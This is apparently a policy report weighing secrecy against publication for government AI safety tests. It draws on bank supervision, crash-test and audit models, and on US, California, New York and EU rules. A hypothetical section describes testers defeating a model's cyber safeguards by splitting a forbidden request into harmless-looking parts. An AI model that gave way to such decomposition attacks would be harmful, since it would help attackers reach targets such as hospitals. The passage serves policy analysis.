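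The case for secrecy depends most on the claim that developers would share less if officials published, because only that claim would justify withholding everything, including well-established findings that are useless to an attacker. The danger from attackers justifies withholding methods, details of dangerous capabilities and flaws the developer has not yet fixed, but not the name of a tested model or the fact that a test took place. Officials can reduce the risk that findings will be misread by writing carefully and waiting until they are sure. They can also write separate reports for the developer and the public.

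### Wills's case for supervising developers

Some people want governments to copy bank supervision in full, including its legal powers and confidential findings, but they have said little about who should read the findings. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which Wills wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it.

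Under his scheme, the legislature would first forbid certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, interview employees and sit in on internal meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

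Wills argues that supervision suits a field in which companies know more than officials and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Officials can build expertise now and hold off on rigid rules that would soon be outdated. They would also learn about models that companies use internally and have not announced, which tests before public release can easily miss. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the academic article behind the summary, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, and where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion.

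He sets three conditions for making supervision of AI work: information security, technical expertise and a clearly defined scope. Publishing findings is not among them. Supervisors would hold sensitive technical details, so they would need protection against accidental leaks and against attackers seeking the companies' secrets. Bennett would address the same problem by having supervisors do their deepest examinations at the developer's offices, without taking home a copy of the model.

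Publication is also not among the remedies Wills proposes for regulatory capture, the tendency of regulators to start serving the companies they oversee. The list, which Bennett quotes from the article, includes moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before they take a job in the industry, examining the same issue at several companies at once, and having other organizations review the supervisors' work. Most of these measures would help a government monitor its own staff, but none would let the public do so.

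Bennett, who supports supervision, is more worried about secrecy. He thinks capture is the one common problem of regulation that supervision makes worse, because supervisors have wide discretion and use much of it in secret. They may go easy on companies whose staff they admire or hope to join. He adds that the same conditions can let supervisors demand too much of a company.

Bank-style supervision is possible without bank-style secrecy. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes that AI developers accept supervision by contract, cites the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank. When rumors spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings, and suspended or expelled a bank that failed. The members agreed to this among themselves, without a statute.

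### The case for publication

1. The people whom a dangerous model could hurt are the public, most of whom are not the developer's clients.
2. An official test should give them something better than the developer's word, but a secret test gives them an assurance that nobody can check.
3. Officials can bend a standard that nobody else has read.
4. Outside scientists cannot correct methods they cannot see.
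5. Governments should therefore publish their standards and findings, apart from details that would help an attacker.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in a post that the framework is a rulebook for ensuring that technology companies "don't endanger the public", and that a rulebook only those companies can read does not work (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). In a press release, the group also called the framework the only federal check on models before deployment. That overlooks CAISI's own tests, though their results aren't public either.

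On September 9 the group and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, sent President Trump a letter signed by more than two dozen other organizations. These included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group that often takes the other side in arguments about regulation. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), says that the government has "an unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Its main argument is that the public needs a way to oversee the government, which will see the most important new technology first and may be able to keep everyone else from using it. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these matters.

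Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, gives the fullest explanation of why a secret test provides so little assurance. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of regulation in general. In his view, an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on whether a developer's safety claims are sound. It also helps businesses that use the model judge, when something goes wrong, whether to blame the model or the way they used it. When the criteria, the evaluators and the results are all secret, outsiders have to take the word of the White House and the companies.

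Londoño also asks whether people harmed by a model could still hold its developer liable if the developer made a false safety claim and the government cleared the model anyway. The developer might defend itself by citing an official review whose contents an injured customer could not see.

The current standards seem loose, which supports the argument that officials could bend them. Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials need some room for judgment in a fast-moving field, but when the terms are vague and the document is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two similar models alike.

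According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reviews in the eight weeks after the June order appeared to have no published criteria, defined timelines or legal basis beyond government pressure. In that period, the government acted against Anthropic, whose frontier models were shut down for 19 days. Londoño points out that when reviews are secret, people can suspect that one company got approval through political connections or that officials punished another for lacking them, and an honest official cannot prove otherwise.

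The coalition letter also warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies could help them entrench their position. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, said that governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her complaint is partly about who runs the review. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Associated Press's November story about CAISSI, describes critics' fears that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. In the same story, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, hoped that the government would appoint "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". She did not ask for publication there, but if people can't see the results, they have little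 to go on except the character and independence of the testers.

Publishing the findings and methods of government AI safety tests would let other scientists correct mistakes in them. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote in a letter published by his office that open findings benefit "future researchers" and the wider research community. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only whether an agent asked to book a flight had booked the right one. An evaluator who does not look at every step could miss a serious mistake along the way. If a government test had the same defect, the testers might not notice, and other scientists could point it out only if they knew how the test worked.

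Some advocates of publication also dispute that secrecy serves national security. Five Democratic senators argued in an August 3 letter that clear standards would "strengthen, not weaken" national security by preserving the incentive to build and use American models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. Ten days later, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department that the rise of Chinese AI was riskier for the United States because CAISI refused to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. He asked for the specific reasons officials had blocked its reports (Khanna, 2026).

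Publishing the rules of a voluntary program might even help it recruit developers. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing would not submit their models because they did not know enough about what they would be agreeing to. A developer may find it hard to trust a review whose rules it has not read, so trust can also be a reason to publish them. A developer could still want its own results kept secret.

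The critics do not all want the same things published, and the main published demands all leave room for some secrecy:

| Who | What they want published | What they accept withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Budd's office, June 26 | CAISI's research on models | Whatever the government cannot publish |
| Office of Senator Schiff, with four other senators, August 3 | The process and standards for deciding that a model is a security risk | Classified details, in an annex to the reply |
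| Londoño, August 10 | Definitions, criteria and the results of evaluations | Information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, September 9 | The framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details | Portions that confidentiality or national security requires |

Only Budd and Londoño address test results. The other two demands concern the rules, so the government could meet both in full without telling the public what it found in any model.

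### The comparison with car crash tests

People who want AI test results published often compare the tests with car safety tests. The Associated Press made the same comparison in its November story. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and measures the effects on the dummies. It analyzes the data, shares them with the public and sets national safety standards. The Semafor columnist compared AI testing with both car safety tests and drug approval, and wrote that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to keep people safe.

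The comparison with government car tests supports publishing the rules of AI tests. Carmakers know what the agency measures, and few people think this makes the test worthless. The government also publishes unflattering facts about named products from rich, influential companies. Buyers can use the results to compare cars, but a hospital choosing between two AI models can't consult any federal results for the American ones.

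The comparison with car crash tests works less well for the findings. Some AI findings could help a stranger misuse a model, whereas knowing that a car protects its driver poorly does not help anyone cause a crash. The road safety agency can also test a car that is already on sale, but the testers of an unreleased model need the developer to give it to them. Bennett notes that finance and nuclear power have widely agreed measures of risk, while AI does not yet have one for the safety of a model. The Semafor columnist went further and suggested that the government had little worth hiding yet, comparing AI today to the airplanes of the 1920s. Supporters of secrecy can cite the immaturity of the science as a reason to hold back results that the public would overrate. Supporters of publication can reply that a young science needs outside criticism more than a mature one does.

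An independent inspector or a congressional committee could check secret tests if it could read every report, question the testers under oath and say publicly whether the work was sound. This would weaken the case for publication, which depends most on the claim that nobody can check the testers unless the public can. Even if no findings were published, officials would find it risky to bend a standard, and the public would have more than the developer's word to rely on. Customers and outside scientists would still lose something by not seeing the findings, but the debate would then be mainly about whether the overseers did their job.

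## Proposals for confidential detail with a public summary

Tiered disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and publication. A few people get the full findings, the public gets a summary, and overseers get more detail than the public. This keeps private the details that would help an attacker, while giving outsiders a regular statement they can hold officials to. The proposals differ mainly in who writes the summary and who decides what to leave out.

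### The 2026 proposals on bank secrecy

American bank regulators have begun to argue that examination secrecy goes too far. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, a speech she gave as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Bowman (2026) called the definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI) "vague and over-broad". A bank that learns of a new kind of fraud may be unable to warn other banks if the information counts as CSI. Fear of criminal penalties also discourages banks from sharing information about cyber defenses. Bowman added that the restrictions can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors" and that the Federal Reserve was reviewing them.

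In December 2025 the Federal Reserve published one of the manuals its staff use to supervise the largest banks, and Bowman promised to publish more. The nearest equivalent for AI, the White House testing framework, remains unpublished.

In June, Republican senator Hagerty (2026) asked four financial regulators to let banks show confidential supervisory information (CSI) to members of Congress and the Treasury Secretary, in confidence and at the bank's discretion. He accepted that confidentiality helps banks and examiners speak candidly, but complained that officials had used it to avoid scrutiny. Under a former chairman, the FDIC had sent banks letters telling them to "pause" services involving digital assets. Because the letters were CSI, the banks could not make them public and had little chance to alert Congress or go to court.

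A bank would use this right if it thought its examiners were bullying it, but would have no reason to if they had overlooked a hole in its accounts. Hagerty's proposal would therefore expose supervisors who are too harsh more often than those who are too lenient. The same would be true of AI tests if the developer alone chose what to show Congress.

The FDIC published its proposal on June 30. The agency has found that it routinely approves many of the requests its current rules require banks to submit. Under the proposal, a bank with a business reason could share confidential information with its affiliates, lawyers, auditors, majority shareholder and service providers without asking the FDIC first. It could also share the information with a person it had offered a senior executive post, and with up to three possible merger partners over five years. Recipients outside the bank's corporate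 group would sign a confidentiality agreement that the FDIC could enforce in court. For anyone else, the FDIC would decide whether there was "good cause", weighing factors such as whether the information was available elsewhere and whether its release would threaten financial stability.

In August the OCC (2026) proposed to split its non-public information into confidential supervisory information (CSI) and everything else, such as confidential facts about the OCC's own finances that it has shared with another agency. The OCC calls this a "two-tiered disclosure framework", but neither tier is meant for the public.

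A bank could share CSI without permission in six situations, as long as doing so was necessary or appropriate for effective supervision. The recipients would be:

- an affiliate, with no special conditions
- a service provider incorporated in the United States, under a confidentiality agreement, with the bank keeping a log of the kinds of information it shared
- a candidate for a senior executive post, one at a time and with the approval of the bank's board
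- up to three possible merger partners, which would have to agree not to refer to the CSI in the deal
- a possible merger partner's US-based lawyers and consultants
- a nonprofit that combines information from several banks

The last of these comes closest to a public summary. A bank could give its CSI to a university or a think tank under a written agreement for a specific, time-limited project. The nonprofit could publish combined results that identified no bank. A trade association could use the same material to lobby for its members. The bank would decide whether to take part, and the nonprofit would write the summary. The FDIC has only asked for comments on this idea. It wants to know how to stop readers from working out which bank the data describe, and what to do if the published summaries are inaccurate.

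The FDIC and the OCC would also open up records that are at least 25 years old. The FDIC would leave their release mostly to the banks, while the OCC would stop withholding them in response to FOIA requests unless it had good cause. The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved have left and the criticisms no longer describe the bank, so publication is unlikely to make anyone less candid. The same reasoning would support a much shorter period for AI, because a developer may repair a flaw in weeks and replace the model within a year or two.

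The proposals widen private sharing but add only old records and combined data to what is published. A depositor would learn nothing more about their bank's current rating. The OCC's list of recipients omits members of Congress, so it does not meet Hagerty's main request.

The OCC would also keep the power to block banks from sharing confidential supervisory information with other federal agencies. A bank would send the OCC a copy of what it wanted to share, and the OCC would have 15 days to object if the recipient was the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, or 30 days if it was another federal agency. If the OCC did not object in time, the bank could share the information. A testing agency could adopt the same default and publish a summary on a fixed date unless someone gave a reason to stop it.

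Neither rule appears to be final. The comment periods closed on October 5, according to Morrison Foerster. Two weeks later, Meyerson and Allexon (2026), in *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues*, still described the OCC's text as a proposal.

### Proposals for AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest plan for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want private auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. They argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many details should stay confidential and only experts can interpret them. Other industries handle this by having independent auditors read the sensitive material and publish conclusions.

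The full audit report would go to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Outsiders would get a summarized or redacted version. Each report would follow a standard structure covering the audit's scope, its conclusions and reasoning, and how much confidence it justified. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. The top two are not yet technically feasible.

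Each report would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and would expire when those conditions change. A bank's rating can stay roughly accurate for a year, but a developer can change a model's filters in an afternoon, so a summary without an expiry condition could soon mislead readers.

The developer could correct factual errors before publication but would have no say over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

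*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper that cites the New York clearing house, instead proposes that developers keep a record of every important decision, such as releasing a model. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

The central rule in *Who Can Say No?* is that secrecy applies "to the content, never to the existence of the record." A supervisor would read the whole record. The public would learn that the record existed, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone had challenged it and how it turned out. Only the supervisor would know the names of objectors, so that junior staff could object without retaliation. Anything withheld from the public summary would need a stated reason and time limit.

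This rule was written for companies' decisions, but it would transfer easily to government tests. The public would know that officials had tested a model and when, even if it learned little about the result. The White House framework doesn't require either side to disclose even that. Announcing a test of an unannounced model would reveal the developer's plans, so the rule would need to be changed to delay the notice until the developer released or cancelled the model.

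In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators could see much more than a government tester who gets a model shortly before release. But *Who Can Say No?* describes the promise as one about access, so the evaluators' contracts with the developers would have to settle what they may publish. Brundage and colleagues note that the public can rarely see such contracts, and that developers can strongly influence when assessments based on private information happen, what they cover and whether anyone publishes them.

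An evaluator who needed the developer's consent to publish would be much like a bank consultant who reads an examination report and must keep it confidential. To keep the details confidential but make a summary public, the contract would have to give the evaluator the right to publish a summary by a certain date. The developer could correct mistakes and request redactions but could not block publication.

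### What state and European laws require

Some laws already combine confidential reports with public summaries, although they mostly cover what developers report about themselves. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

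These confidential submissions are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on critical incidents. It may pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

SB 53 also has a redaction rule that other governments could copy. A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. The developer makes the redactions itself, but an investigator can later compare the two versions.

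New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law places a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the office will publish annual reports. The department has experience with keeping supervisory information confidential and with releasing it, as it did in 2017 when it published the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ's confidential ratings.

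Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Unlike American bank rules, the article does not make the information government property or stop a developer from publishing its own results.

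The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, provides for a public summary. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. They must publish a summarized version only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may cut whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer usually makes the first judgment about whether publication is necessary.

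| Design | Who reads the detail | What the public gets, and when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC and OCC proposals | The bank and a wider circle of business partners | Records more than 25 years old; under the OCC's version, combined data from several banks | The bank, within conditions set by the agency |
| Hagerty's request | Members of Congress and the Treasury Secretary | Nothing | The bank |
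| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors, the developer's board and executives, sometimes regulators | A summary or redacted report after an audit | Auditors and the developer |
| *Who Can Say No?* | A supervisor | A summary of each important decision, with a reason and a period for anything missing | The developer, checked by the supervisor |
| California, SB 53 | The state emergency office | The developer's own report at release; from 2027, yearly anonymized information on incidents | The developer, then the state |
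| EU Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office | The developer's summary, where necessary | The developer, checked by the AI Office |

### One finding under three rules

A hypothetical case shows why the disclosure rule matters. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 15, 2027. On March 5, government testers find that they can get past its cyber safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into several harmless-looking ones. In 14 of 20 attempts, the model writes working code for breaking into a hospital's network. By March 12 the developer has a partial repair that cuts the successes to 3 in 20. A complete repair will take until April 30.

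Because an attacker can keep trying, a rate of three successes in 20 may be worse than it sounds. If each attempt has a 15 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96 percent.

**Bank-style secrecy.** On March 8 the testers send the developer a report, which remains the agency's property. The developer releases the model on March 15 with the partial repair. It cannot mention the finding in its system card without permission, and it cannot advertise the repair. If the agency also adopted something like the OCC's proposal, the developer could show the report to its lawyers and the company that hosts its model. The government does not tip off attackers, but it also does not warn a hospital's security team, which might have watched for this kind of attack. The developer completes the repair on April 30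 without outsiders learning that there was a problem. Under the OCC's 25-year rule, a member of the public could obtain the report in March 2052.

**Full publication.** On March 8 the agency publishes the report, including the method. Nobody can use the method on the new model until the release, but it may work on other models already on sale. The developer can release on March 15 with a weakness that attackers can read about, or wait 46 days for the complete repair. Publication puts the most pressure on the developer to wait. It may also put users of existing models at risk, and if the developer releases on time anyway, hospitals are in more danger than if the agency had kept the report secret.

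Under tiered disclosure, the full report goes to the developer and to an overseer outside the testing agency on March 8. On March 15, the day of the release, the agency publishes a one-page notice. It gives the dates of the test, the type of safeguard that failed, the results before and after the partial repair, the date by which the developer expects to finish the repair, and the name of the official who decided to withhold the method. From the notice, the hospital's security team knows to be more careful for six weeks. After April 30 the testers repeat the test, and on May 14 the agency publishes the method unless the overseer approves a delay in writing, with a reason and a new date.

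Even a one-page notice helps attackers a little, because they learn from it that the cyber safeguards have a gap worth looking for. The April 30 deadline is also weaker than it looks, because if the developer missed it, the overseer would be unlikely to order the agency to publish a method that still worked. The agency could instead announce that the developer had missed the deadline, which would embarrass the company without giving attackers the method.

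Existing laws would reveal little of this. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers actual harm and loss of control, so a weakness that testers find before release would not count and would not appear in California's annual report. In Europe, the finding could reach the AI Office in the developer's report, and the public might learn of it from the summary if the developer thought it necessary to include it.

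### Empty summaries and the problem of policing them

The value of tiered disclosure depends on its summaries, and a summary can be accurate but useless. In the invented case, the agency could write that "testers and the developer worked together to strengthen the model's safeguards before release." That would be true, but the hospital would not know that the safeguards still failed in 3 of 20 attempts. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that readers of current AI assessments often cannot tell whether someone has softened a negative finding or left it out.

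If a fixed form required every public notice to give the number of attempts and successes, an official would have to either report the figures or leave a visible blank. But officials would still choose what to count, and testers who expect to publish a success rate may prefer tests that produce a reassuring one. Small samples also make the rate uncertain. If 3 of 20 attempts succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent, and a one-page notice may not have room to explain that.

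Anonymized summaries have another weakness when there are few companies. The United States has thousands of banks, so a regulator can report how many have poor ratings without identifying any. CAISI had agreements with five developers. If it reported that "one developer's safeguards failed," journalists might identify the developer within a day, and the other four would be under suspicion until then. The FDIC asked how to prevent readers from identifying a bank in combined data. For frontier AI, it may be simpler to name the model.

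Someone also has to decide what is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. The developer knows most about the damage disclosure could do, but has the strongest motive to exaggerate it. The testing agency has no product to sell, but it may want to hide a weakness it missed or a test it ran badly. An outside overseer has less to hide, but needs people who understand the findings well enough to disagree with the testers. Such people are scarce, and many work for the developers or the agency.

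In the bank proposals, the OCC decided against letting a bank's parent company share CSI as freely as the bank itself, partly because it does not supervise the parent and would find it harder to check whether the parent was following the conditions. It has not ruled the idea out. It also asked whether business partners might pressure banks into handing over CSI as a condition of doing business. Large customers could make the same demand of an AI developer and see the full findings, while small customers would get the one-page notice.

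A finding may also belong to more than one government. CSBS, which represents state bank regulators, warned the FDIC that documents that seem entirely federal can contain confidential information from state agencies. The American and British institutes have tested models together, and one of them could publish a summary that revealed information the other had promised to keep secret. The governments would need to agree on one disclosure rule before a joint test began, and they would probably adopt the stricter government's rule.

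## Does secrecy make developers more candid?

The idea that secrecy makes people more candid with officials is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, even in banking. Bankers and their regulators have said for so long that secrecy keeps bank examinations honest that courts now treat it as common sense. Defenders of secret AI tests similarly argue that developers will tell officials more if nobody else hears it.

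### What the courts assumed

The best-known statement of the idea that secrecy encourages candor came from a shareholder lawsuit. Investors in Fleet/Norstar Financial Group, a bank holding company, claimed that its officers had inflated the share price between September 1989 and April 1990 by making optimistic statements about its loans while the New England property market declined. The investors sought the examiners' reports to prove what the officers knew. Fleet said federal law forbade it to hand them over, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve also refused, so the investors subpoenaed both agencies.

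A trial judge ordered the agencies to produce whatever they had already given to Fleet, along with the factual parts of examiners' notes of interviews with the bank's staff. The agencies appealed. In *Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency* (1992), Judge Ginsburg of the D.C. Circuit held that an agency keeps its privilege, the right to withhold documents from a lawsuit, even after it has shown a report to the bank. He sent that part of the case back for the trial judge to weigh the legal considerations properly.

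In a passage quoted in Thomson Reuters' *A Practical Guide to the Bank Examiner Privilege*, Ginsburg wrote that supervision is informal and more or less continuous, so bankers must be "open and forthcoming" and examiners "frank" in return. He thought these conditions "could not be met as well" without a privilege, which is a fairly modest claim. A 2013 New York ruling, quoted in National Law Review's *Does Your Outside Counsel Firm Understand Bank Examination Privilege*, went further and called "absolute candor" essential to effective bank supervision.

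The outcome of the 1992 case is awkward for the candor argument. Ginsburg upheld the order to release the factual parts of the interview notes, which recorded what Fleet's people had told the examiners. The privilege protects the examiners' opinions and recommendations much better than the facts a banker volunteers, and a court can order the release of even the opinions and recommendations if a litigant's need is strong enough.

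The privilege does not apply in some lawsuits. According to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, an article in a Yale law journal's bulletin, federal courts follow state privilege rules in cases that turn on state law, even when the records belong to a federal agency. In 2015 a federal court in Kentucky decided that FDIC and Federal Reserve examination records were not protected, because Kentucky did not recognize the privilege. The parties settled before the court could reconsider. Delaware, by contrast, bars the use of its confidential supervisory information in any civil action.

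The article warns that this patchwork erodes confidence in the confidentiality of bank examinations. If so, bankers in Kentucky might say less to their examiners than bankers in Delaware. A researcher could test this, but the article reports no such test.

### The missing measurement

A search found no study that measured how openly bankers talk to examiners with and without secrecy, although one may exist. The literature does contain many assertions on the subject, mostly from people who work inside the system. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recorded regulators' concern in 1995 that releasing adverse information, especially preliminary conclusions, would make examiners write less candidly and bank officials less willing to open their records. Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special* describes a confidential examination as needing a "free flow of communication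 in conditions of high trust".

Courts have extended the assumption that secrecy encourages candor even to banks that no longer operate. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* (2022) notes that they have let agencies withhold these banks' records in order to promote "frank cooperation". Since a closed bank has nothing left to tell an examiner, the argument has to be that releasing its records would make bankers elsewhere more guarded, which is possible but even harder to show.

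Candor is hard to observe, because an examiner who never hears about a problem does not know that a banker kept quiet. An agency could still learn something by recording whether the company raised each reported problem or the examiners found it, then checking whether the share that companies raised shifted when the disclosure rules changed. AI testing bodies are new, so a log started now would miss little of their history.

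### Why a bank would confess

If the candor argument is true, publishing the results of routine annual bank examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information, as Prescott and Slivinski (2009) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*. They distinguished these examinations from a one-off stress test, whose results might usefully inform the market.

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin 2015), a theoretical paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, treats the question in more detail. In Berlin's model, a bank knows whether it is strong or weak, but the regulator does not. The regulator wants a weak bank to raise more capital, which is expensive for its owners, so a weak bank is tempted to claim that it is strong.

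Suppose the regulator keeps what it learns secret. When a bank claims to be strong, the regulator investigates and discovers the truth with probability *m*. If it discovers nothing, it takes the bank at its word and lets it operate without extra capital with probability *p*ₕ. A weak bank that lies therefore escapes the requirement with probability (1 − *m*) × *p*ₕ. If *p*ₗ is the chance that a weak bank escapes after admitting its weakness, the bank will admit it only when

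*p*ₗ ≥ (1 − *m*) × *p*ₕ.

If the regulator catches 60 percent of lies and never demands extra capital from a bank it believes to be strong, it has to let off at least 40 percent of the weak banks that tell the truth. That minimum falls to 10 percent if it catches 90 percent of lies.

In this model, secrecy alone does not make banks candid. Investors can see when a regulator makes a bank raise capital, even if the regulator keeps its findings secret, and banks dislike raising capital anyway. To get honest answers, the regulator also has to be lenient, which Berlin calls forbearance. Forbearance leaves some weak banks with too little capital, and investors who know this charge banks more to borrow. A regulator that publishes everything avoids these problems but spends more on investigation and demands too much capital overall. Berlin finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy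 when the regulator's own methods are very inaccurate.

Berlin assumes that bankers respond to these incentives, so his paper, like the court's opinion, doesn't measure candor. It does show that a regulator can use good detection or leniency in place of trust. Heavy punishment could also replace trust, and Berlin notes that large penalties would make honesty very easy to obtain. But his model rules them out by assumption, so a bank that lies faces, at worst, the capital requirement it should have had in the first place.

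An American AI developer can refuse to deal with the regulator, which a bank in the model cannot do. His finding about inaccurate regulators therefore may not favor publishing AI tests, even though the science of AI testing is young.

### What banks have to tell

In practice, bank regulators rely on legal powers as well as trust. Section 481 of title 12 of the United States Code gives examiners of national banks access to all of a bank's affairs, and section 1820(d) requires regular on-site examinations of insured banks, which the banks cannot decline. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process*, a handbook for examiners, calls these "statutory examinations".

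If a bank will not produce documents in an enforcement case, the agency can subpoena them. The Office of Financial Institution Adjudication's standard form, *Subpoena to Produce Documents*, warns that willful failure to comply is a misdemeanor under 12 U.S.C. 1818(n), punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Lying carries heavier penalties. Corruptly obstructing an examination can bring up to five years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1517, and making a false entry in a bank's books to deceive an examiner can bring up to 30 years under 18 U.S.C. 1005.

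Bank regulators claim that they can demand even a bank's privileged legal advice. *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes this. But a bank that does give an examiner a privileged email from its lawyer can still withhold the email from an opponent in court, under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). This rule removes one reason for banks to stay silent without keeping the examiner's conclusions secret, and a legislature could copy it for AI developers.

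Chief Judge Wright had these powers in mind when he gave the cooperation argument little weight in *Consumers Union v. Heimann*. He was right about documents and direct answers, but less clearly right about things a subpoena cannot describe, such as a risk manager's feeling that a trading desk is making too much money. If secrecy makes bankers more candid, it probably does so mainly about their hunches and early doubts.

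An American AI developer has far more freedom to stay quiet than a bank. It can decline to submit a model, or submit one and explain nothing about it. The general federal law on false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie knowingly to federal officials about something that matters to their work, and this should cover a developer that deceives CAISI. But a company normally commits no crime by withholding a fact that no law requires it to disclose.

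American testers therefore offer developers confidentiality in return for access, along with feedback on safety improvements, which NIST planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic under the first agreements in 2024. A banker who dislikes publicity can say less in meetings, but a developer can withhold its model from testing altogether. On this reasoning, publication should be riskier for AI testers than for bank examiners.

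### The British evidence

Developers seem willing to give UK AISI models to test even though it publishes results. The institute published its results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI later gave it GPT-6 Astra before release, with the cyber filters switched off. The institute then published an unflattering result about Astra as well.

The American record before June 2026 suggests the same thing, though less clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the American center after it published reports on their models in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026, when it could still publish, although by then its reports were mostly about Chinese models. There is no public sign that the halt to publication in June made developers more forthcoming. The people who told Transformer in July that CAISI was testing models as it always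 had did not describe any improvement.

Publication is only one of many differences between the two countries. UK AISI may let developers comment on drafts, in which case OpenAI could have corrected mistakes or argued for softer wording before anyone else read the Astra report. The institute also chooses what to publish, and a developer that agreed to selective publication might refuse if the institute promised to publish everything. The Astra result came from a version of the model that OpenAI's customers cannot use, so the company could reasonably expect to lose few sales.

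The British institute also has more to offer developers. It has a much larger budget than CAISI, which has only about $15 million to spend this year, and over three times the staff, according to Transformer. Developers may accept unwelcome publicity from testers who find flaws that others miss. If so, good testing can persuade developers to grant access, as secrecy is supposed to, and CAISI might gain more from a larger budget than from the ban on its reports.

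Developers probably also worry about what a government will do with a finding. UK AISI has no power to regulate the leading American developers. But in the United States, the June export controls on two Anthropic models came days after CAISI appears to have tested them. Even if the test had little influence on the decision, developers would notice the timing, and a promise not to publish would do little to reassure those worried about export controls.

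The British case is strong evidence that publication doesn't drive developers away, but it is much weaker evidence about whether publication leads them to withhold some information. OpenAI might have told UK AISI even more about Astra if promised confidentiality, and outsiders can't know.

### Private first, public later

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best-documented success of private reporting, the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent after CAISI reported flaws in it. OpenAI disclosed the episode only after the repair, so the disclosure did not alert attackers to flaws they could still exploit.

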